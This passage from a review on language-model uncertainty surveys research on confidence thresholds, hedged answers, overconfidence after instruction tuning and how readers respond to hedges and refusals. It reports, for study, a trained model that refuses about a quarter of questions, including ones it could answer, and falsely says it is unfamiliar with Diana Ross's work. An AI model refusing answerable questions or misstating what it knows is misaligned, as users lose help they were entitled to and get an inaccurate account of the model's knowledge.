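Detecting this requires asking the same questions at several thresholds, because the refusal rate at one threshold can't reveal it. A model with fixed beliefs should never refuse a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. These models did so on an average of 13.5% of the questions.

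A second test gave the models one of their own answers, the probability that it was correct, and the rule, so they did not have to estimate that probability themselves. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Better estimates of their own accuracy would therefore not have been enough to make these models follow the threshold.

Larger models adjust more to the confidence threshold, but not accurately. GPT-4o refused more often as the threshold rose, but when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to refuse as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, well below its confidence. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also refused more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than if they had refused every question.

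In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve refusals using only a prompt. They told the model to state its confidence, said it would score 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for refusing, and gave it five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." When the model refused, they prompted it again for its best guess to measure how many correct answers it had withheld.

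On PopQA, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top did slightly better, withholding 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, the prompt did better than the ranking.

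The models still didn't follow the announced scoring, under which answering scores better than refusing only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini's answers earned an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 for refusing, and the other two models also averaged below 0.4. Zong and colleagues then raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering unless it was more than 99% sure. But the share of wrong answers it withheld stayed at about 47%. Raising the reward for refusing from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%.

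A more dependable remedy is to collect an answer and a confidence for every question, then apply the threshold in software. For the small open models, a threshold of 0.5 on recalibrated P(True) released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. A threshold of 0.75 released 17%, with 82% correct, and a threshold of 0.9 released 4%, with 89% correct. The recalibration needs labelled questions similar to those users will ask. Recalibrating on TriviaQA and testing on PopQA gave a worse result at 0.75 than refusing every question.

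Finetuning OLMo 3 to follow thresholds was less successful. The model answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, which it had seen in training, but only 17% at 0.3, a looser threshold it hadn't seen. After training on more thresholds, it answered fewer questions at stricter thresholds, but the behaviour remained fragile. At 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer over 90% of the questions, though each had refused most of them without that line.

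### Stale labels and overconfidence after training

Suppose a model gives the composer's date of birth as 12 March 1874 in six of ten samples, and a developer finetunes it to add "probably". If later training teaches the model the date, it may still write "probably". A model can also lose a fact but keep the confident wording.

To find stale hedges, a developer can sample the answers again after each stage of training and check whether the hedges still match how consistent the answers are. Even hedges learned through reinforcement learning need this check, because later training can make them stale.

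Later training can also make a model overconfident in general. *The Alignment Paradox* uses 22,267 factual questions to compare five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the versions that developers trained to follow instructions. It measures confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer. The base models gave wrong answers with at least 95% confidence on 0.2–0.5% of the questions, and the instruction-tuned models did so on 2.5–9.3%.

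The base models' highest confidences were also reliable. Only 3 to 4% of the answers they gave with at least 95% confidence were wrong, compared with 11 to 26% for the instruction-tuned versions. Much of the increase comes from the chat format. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B's confident errors rose from 63 to 1,630 after instruction tuning, but fell to 864 when the tuned model received the same kind of plain prompt as the base model. About half of the increase therefore remained without the chat format, compared with about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B.

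Researchers disagree about whether this training destroys the information a model needs to hedge well or only inflates its confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51, close to chance, in instruction-tuned ones. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found less damage. Preference optimisation raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points in four model families, but rescaling the probabilities with a single number removed nearly all of the increase, and the AUROC hardly changed.

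The difference may come from what each study measured. If training makes a model's favourite answer much more likely, repeated samples will nearly always agree, leaving little variation for semantic entropy to measure. The underlying probabilities could still rank the answers well. If so, developers should recalibrate confidence after the last stage of training rather than rely only on agreement between samples.

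A developer can also change the preference training, which normally keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. *The Alignment Paradox* proposes limiting this gap according to how uncertain the model is. With Mistral-7B, the limit reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary preference optimisation. Both studies used open models much less capable than the best current models, and neither shows how much training increases overconfidence in today's commercial models.

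### Different kinds of doubt

A model asked for a composer's date of birth may be unsure because it doesn't know the date, or because two composers had the same name and the user didn't specify which. "About 60% sure" could describe either case. In the first, the user should look the date up, and in the second, the model should ask which composer the user means. Yona and colleagues add a third source of doubt, uncertainty about how the developer wants the model to behave.

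Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. Some questions lacked the information needed for a single answer, such as maths problems with a missing condition. Others had an answer but were very hard without tools. For each question, the model had to either answer, label the question "Data Uncertain" or label itself "Model Uncertain".

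Models were better at identifying faulty questions than at reporting their own limits. On questions that needed knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72 for the first and 29 for the second, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 74 and 67. On maths, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model never used "Model Uncertain" correctly, while the version without reasoning scored 85. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to expect a solution, so they label the question as faulty when they fail to find one. But the score also drops when a model gives a wrong answer, so a low score can reflect overconfidence as well as mistakes about the cause of the doubt. Some reasoning models also don't have this problem. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 90.

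Reinforcement learning on maths problems, some rewritten to remove necessary information, made two small Qwen3 models choose the right label more often without reducing their accuracy. The improvement carried over to factual questions.

A model can also contain a signal that a question has no answer and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters leaned towards starting an answer rather than a refusal. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the parts of the network behind this choice raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points and cut wrongful refusals by more than half. It is one of the few remedies covered here that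 reduced both wrongful refusals and answers to unanswerable questions.

### Errors the model is sure of

Faithful uncertainty can't flag errors the model makes with high confidence. The table gives estimates of how common these errors are. The first row comes from *The Alignment Paradox*. The finance rows use a test from *Confidently Wrong* (2026), and the last two rows use the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues.

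| Model and questions | What counts as sure | Share of all answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, factual questions | Probability of at least 95% | 2.5–9.3% | 5–16% |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | Eight further samples agree | 19% | About 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | Eight further samples agree | 5% | About 13% |
| DeepSeek Flash, trivia | Three further samples agree | 4% | 4 of 9 |
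| Claude Sonnet 5, trivia | Three further samples agree | 2% | 2 of 8 |

The figures vary too widely for a single estimate, and those for the two newest models are based on 17 errors in total. Even so, it seems that faithful hedging would leave a substantial minority of errors unmarked for several of these models, and a majority for one. High probability and agreement also overlap only partly, since the instruction-tuned models in the first row repeated 68% of their high-probability errors when resampled.

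Reasoning makes agreement less informative. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. If *n* answers to a question are wrong and *n*<sub>a</sub> of them give the particular answer *a*, that chance is

sum over wrong answers of *n*<sub>a</sub>(*n*<sub>a</sub> − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If a model gives six wrong answers to a question, four of them identical and the other two each different, the chance that two picked at random match is 12/30, or 40%. On a set of maths problems, reasoning raised the average chance of a match from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also prevented many errors, and questions that the model got wrong more often than right became 2.7 times rarer. Readers therefore see fewer errors,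 but comparing samples is less likely to expose those that remain.

Some consistent errors disappear when the question changes form. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) proposes shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which separates guesses that depend on the prompt from errors that persist. Another test is to ask the model how confident it is in each of several rival answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B's total confidence across the answers tended to be higher on questions it got wrong.

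Asking a second model may not expose a wrong answer, because models can make the same mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same 6 of 46 hard science questions wrong. They sometimes chose the same wrong option, with high agreement among each model's own samples.

*The Alignment Paradox* tested five fixes that need no retraining, including asking the model to correct itself. The fixes removed at most about 8% of the high-confidence errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. *Rewarding Doubt* found that training confidence on known answers can catch some errors that consistency misses, and a search can correct others. But an agent that searches only when it is unsure will not look up a wrong answer it is sure of. Where such an error would be serious, the developer has to require a check however confident the model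 is.

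## What readers do with hedged answers

A hedged error does less harm than an unhedged one only if the reader treats it as doubtful. In the scoring rule for hedged answers, *a* is the fraction of a right answer's benefit that remains after hedging, and *b* is the fraction of a wrong answer's harm that remains. The rule did not specify either value, but experiments with people give rough values for both.

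### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowdworkers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could also search the web.

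First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. People without AI got 74.2% right, so even first-person hedges only brought readers of this unreliable system back to about the accuracy they would have had without it.

An exploratory breakdown shows how often people ended up with the correct answer, depending on whether the AI was right.

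| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answer from a system that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Answer with a general hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The group without AI is a reasonable stand-in for people who get a refusal, since both have to find the answer themselves. Compared with that group, people who got an unhedged answer were 10.6 points more accurate when it was right and 31.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gain was about a third of the loss, as it is for the user with a threshold of 0.75, so an unhedged answer was better than none only if it had at least a 75% chance of being right.

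With a first-person hedge, a right answer added 11.3 points and a wrong one subtracted 12.7, so *a* is about 1, *b* is about 0.4, and the break-even point falls to about 53%. The composer's date of birth, at 60%, would then be worth giving. General hedges roughly halved both the benefit and the harm (*a* and *b* are both near 0.5), so the break-even point stays at 76%.

These break-even points are rough, because they depend on small differences between noisy estimates. The hedges were also random, so people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. Readers might respond more strongly to hedges they had learned to trust.

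The benefit extended to wrong answers that had no hedge. People in the first-person group got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing hedges on other answers seems to have made them warier in general. They were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25.

### Training a model on a listener's reactions

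Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (*LACIE*, 2024) trained a model to phrase its answers so that a listener would accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response, so that the listener couldn't use its own knowledge. The same model, acting as the listener, then decided from the phrasing whether to accept the answer. The researchers used preference optimisation to favour right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

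Five crowdworkers judged answers to 100 trivia questions, skipping any they already knew the answer to. They accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted nearly as many right answers from the trained model (30 of 37) as from the original (31 of 37).

Hedging probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a larger automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from 1% before training, although none of its training examples was a refusal. So some of the "wrong answers" that people rejected were probably refusals. The model also refused questions it could have answered. Before training, it correctly named "Upside Down" as a number one single from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. Afterwards, it replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

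The trained model also learned to sound more confident when it was right, by adding detail or using a more authoritative tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, with 100% confidence and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." That tone would be just as persuasive if the model were confident in a wrong answer.

### How people react to refusals

Several of the experiments covered here show how refusals or doubtful answers affect readers, but none compared the decisions of a group given hedged answers with those of a group given refusals.

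Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 responses each in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Some responses were true and some were false, and four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals among the 18. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals. For those who saw four, the average was 1.4, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

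In one experiment, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones. A developer who trains a model on such ratings would reward guessing. This supports the commercial objection that users prefer decisive answers, but the experiment didn't include hedged answers, and people can be satisfied with an answer that leads them to a bad decision. Refusals also didn't significantly lower people's opinion of the system as a whole.

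Refusals can change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group learned from the instructions that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and then got no advice on two of the decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves financially skilled followed it 53.3% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38.2% if it hadn't. Everyone else followed it 68.1% and 73.4% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

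The AI that always advised may have annoyed the self-described experts by twice recommending a particular option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. Nahar and colleagues found no similar effect on trust. People rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. One possible reason for the difference is that Wolczynski and colleagues told people why the AI would withhold advice.

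A refusal also makes it easier for people to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could see AI advice were less likely to suspend judgement and were about two and a half times as confident, though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly reversed this. A hedged answer also gives the reader a possible answer, so it may have some of the same effect.

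Showing readers more than one possible answer may help when a model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and was right only 46 times. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the rest, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper treats the difference as a sign of overreliance. But people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong, and their accuracy rose by about 10 points overall. This favours showing doubtful answers over withholding them, at least when the reader sees an alternative.

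### How readers turn words into numbers

A verbal hedge works only if the reader takes it to mean roughly what the model meant. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers rate, from 0 to 100, the confidence expressed in 10,000 sentences written by four language models. The researchers consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

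The ratings varied so much that the researchers discarded most of them. For each level of confidence, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average among workers who had followed the instructions, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Carelessness explains part of the variation, since some workers gave outright refusals a score of 100. Careful readers probably disagree less than these workers did.

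Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the ranking of "pretty sure" against "fairly sure" is unreliable. The gap between 4% and 52% is much too large to be chance. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" has almost the same effect as a refusal, so a model that uses it for an answer that is 60% likely to be right would waste most of that answer's value.

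Percentages avoid the ambiguity of words, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misinterpret numerical uncertainty, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. "Probably (about 60%)" would give readers a word and a number, though these experiments didn't test that combination.

The better format also depends on the model. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues prompted models to hedge when unsure and converted the hedges to numbers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the hedges had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.49 for the model's stated percentages. For GPT-5, hedges had an AUROC of 0.53 and percentages 0.72. These scores count a refusal as zero confidence, so they partly reflect how well each model refused. Both models are now old, but a developer can run the same comparison on a new one before choosing a format.

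### Showing doubt inside a long answer

More detailed warnings don't necessarily make readers more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

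Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but they checked less. They opened the answer's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any confidence information, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They seem to have used the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The researchers suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason, so a better-calibrated model might have helped people more.

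*U-Lens* describes a display that shows readers what to check first. It breaks doubtful sentences into specific points, ranks them, and shows what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Eighteen participants used it on one long answer and, on another, used a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each time, they could check only five things before passing the answer to an imagined teammate.

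With the simpler display, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that were correct. With U-Lens, they used 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They also judged the correctness of the checked statements more accurately (72.5% against 62.5%), but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

Six participants worried that following the ranking would break up their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. That is risky because errors the model makes with high confidence won't be in the ranking.

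### When the reader is a program, or sees a copy

Models misread hedges too. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the same sentences that people had rated, and its ratings were typically 14 to 17 points away from the human average, depending on the prompt. A small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7 points. The test used only sentences with at least three ratings left after filtering, so both models might do worse on more ambiguous sentences.

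A program can also reject more right answers than a person would. The simulated listener in *LACIE* accepted 76% of the original model's right answers but only 55% of the trained model's, while people accepted 84% and 81%. Band and colleagues' simulated reader also matched human readers only loosely. Developers who train a model on a simulated reader therefore need to test the result on people. If a program will read the answers, a separate confidence field avoids the problem.

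When someone copies an answer without its hedge, the next reader is in the same position as the people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues who never saw a hedge. Those people did worst when the AI was wrong. The wording that worked best, "I'm not sure, but", is probably also the easiest to lose. People have a reason to cut it when they copy the answer, because it comes at the start and reads oddly in someone else's document.

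Writing down what remains doubtful can help pass the warning on to the next person. Participants in *U-Lens* wrote notes for a teammate about what they had checked and what was still uncertain. Two researchers scored the notes from 0 to 5, and the average was 3.59 with U-Lens and 2.75 with a simpler display. No real teammate used the notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have prevented an error.

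### Which hedges to use, and how many

When a short answer is more likely right than wrong, the evidence favours a first-person hedge that commits to a best guess, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Graz." General phrases such as "there is uncertainty" protect readers less from wrong answers, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is likely to make them discard the answer. If readers must decide whether to act, a percentage is safer than a word that could mean 30% or 70%.

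Giving readers a source to check also helps. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A link beside a doubtful date is therefore likely to help readers more than a paragraph arguing that the date is right.

The evidence on how many hedges to use is weaker. Raters found LoGU's answers more helpful when the training target was to mark 20% of claims rather than 60%, and in the U-Lens experiment, ranking the doubtful points helped readers avoid wasted checks. Both results favour marking a few specific claims over shading every uncertain word. But LoGU's raters could see which claims were wrong, and the U-Lens experiment changed both the number of marks and the information that came with them, so developers can't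 use either result to decide what share of claims to mark.

Most of these participants were paid to answer questions that didn't affect their own lives, in sessions of about half an hour or less. Someone asking about their own symptoms might take a hedge more seriously. But participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw only four hedges each, and someone who sees dozens a day may stop noticing them.
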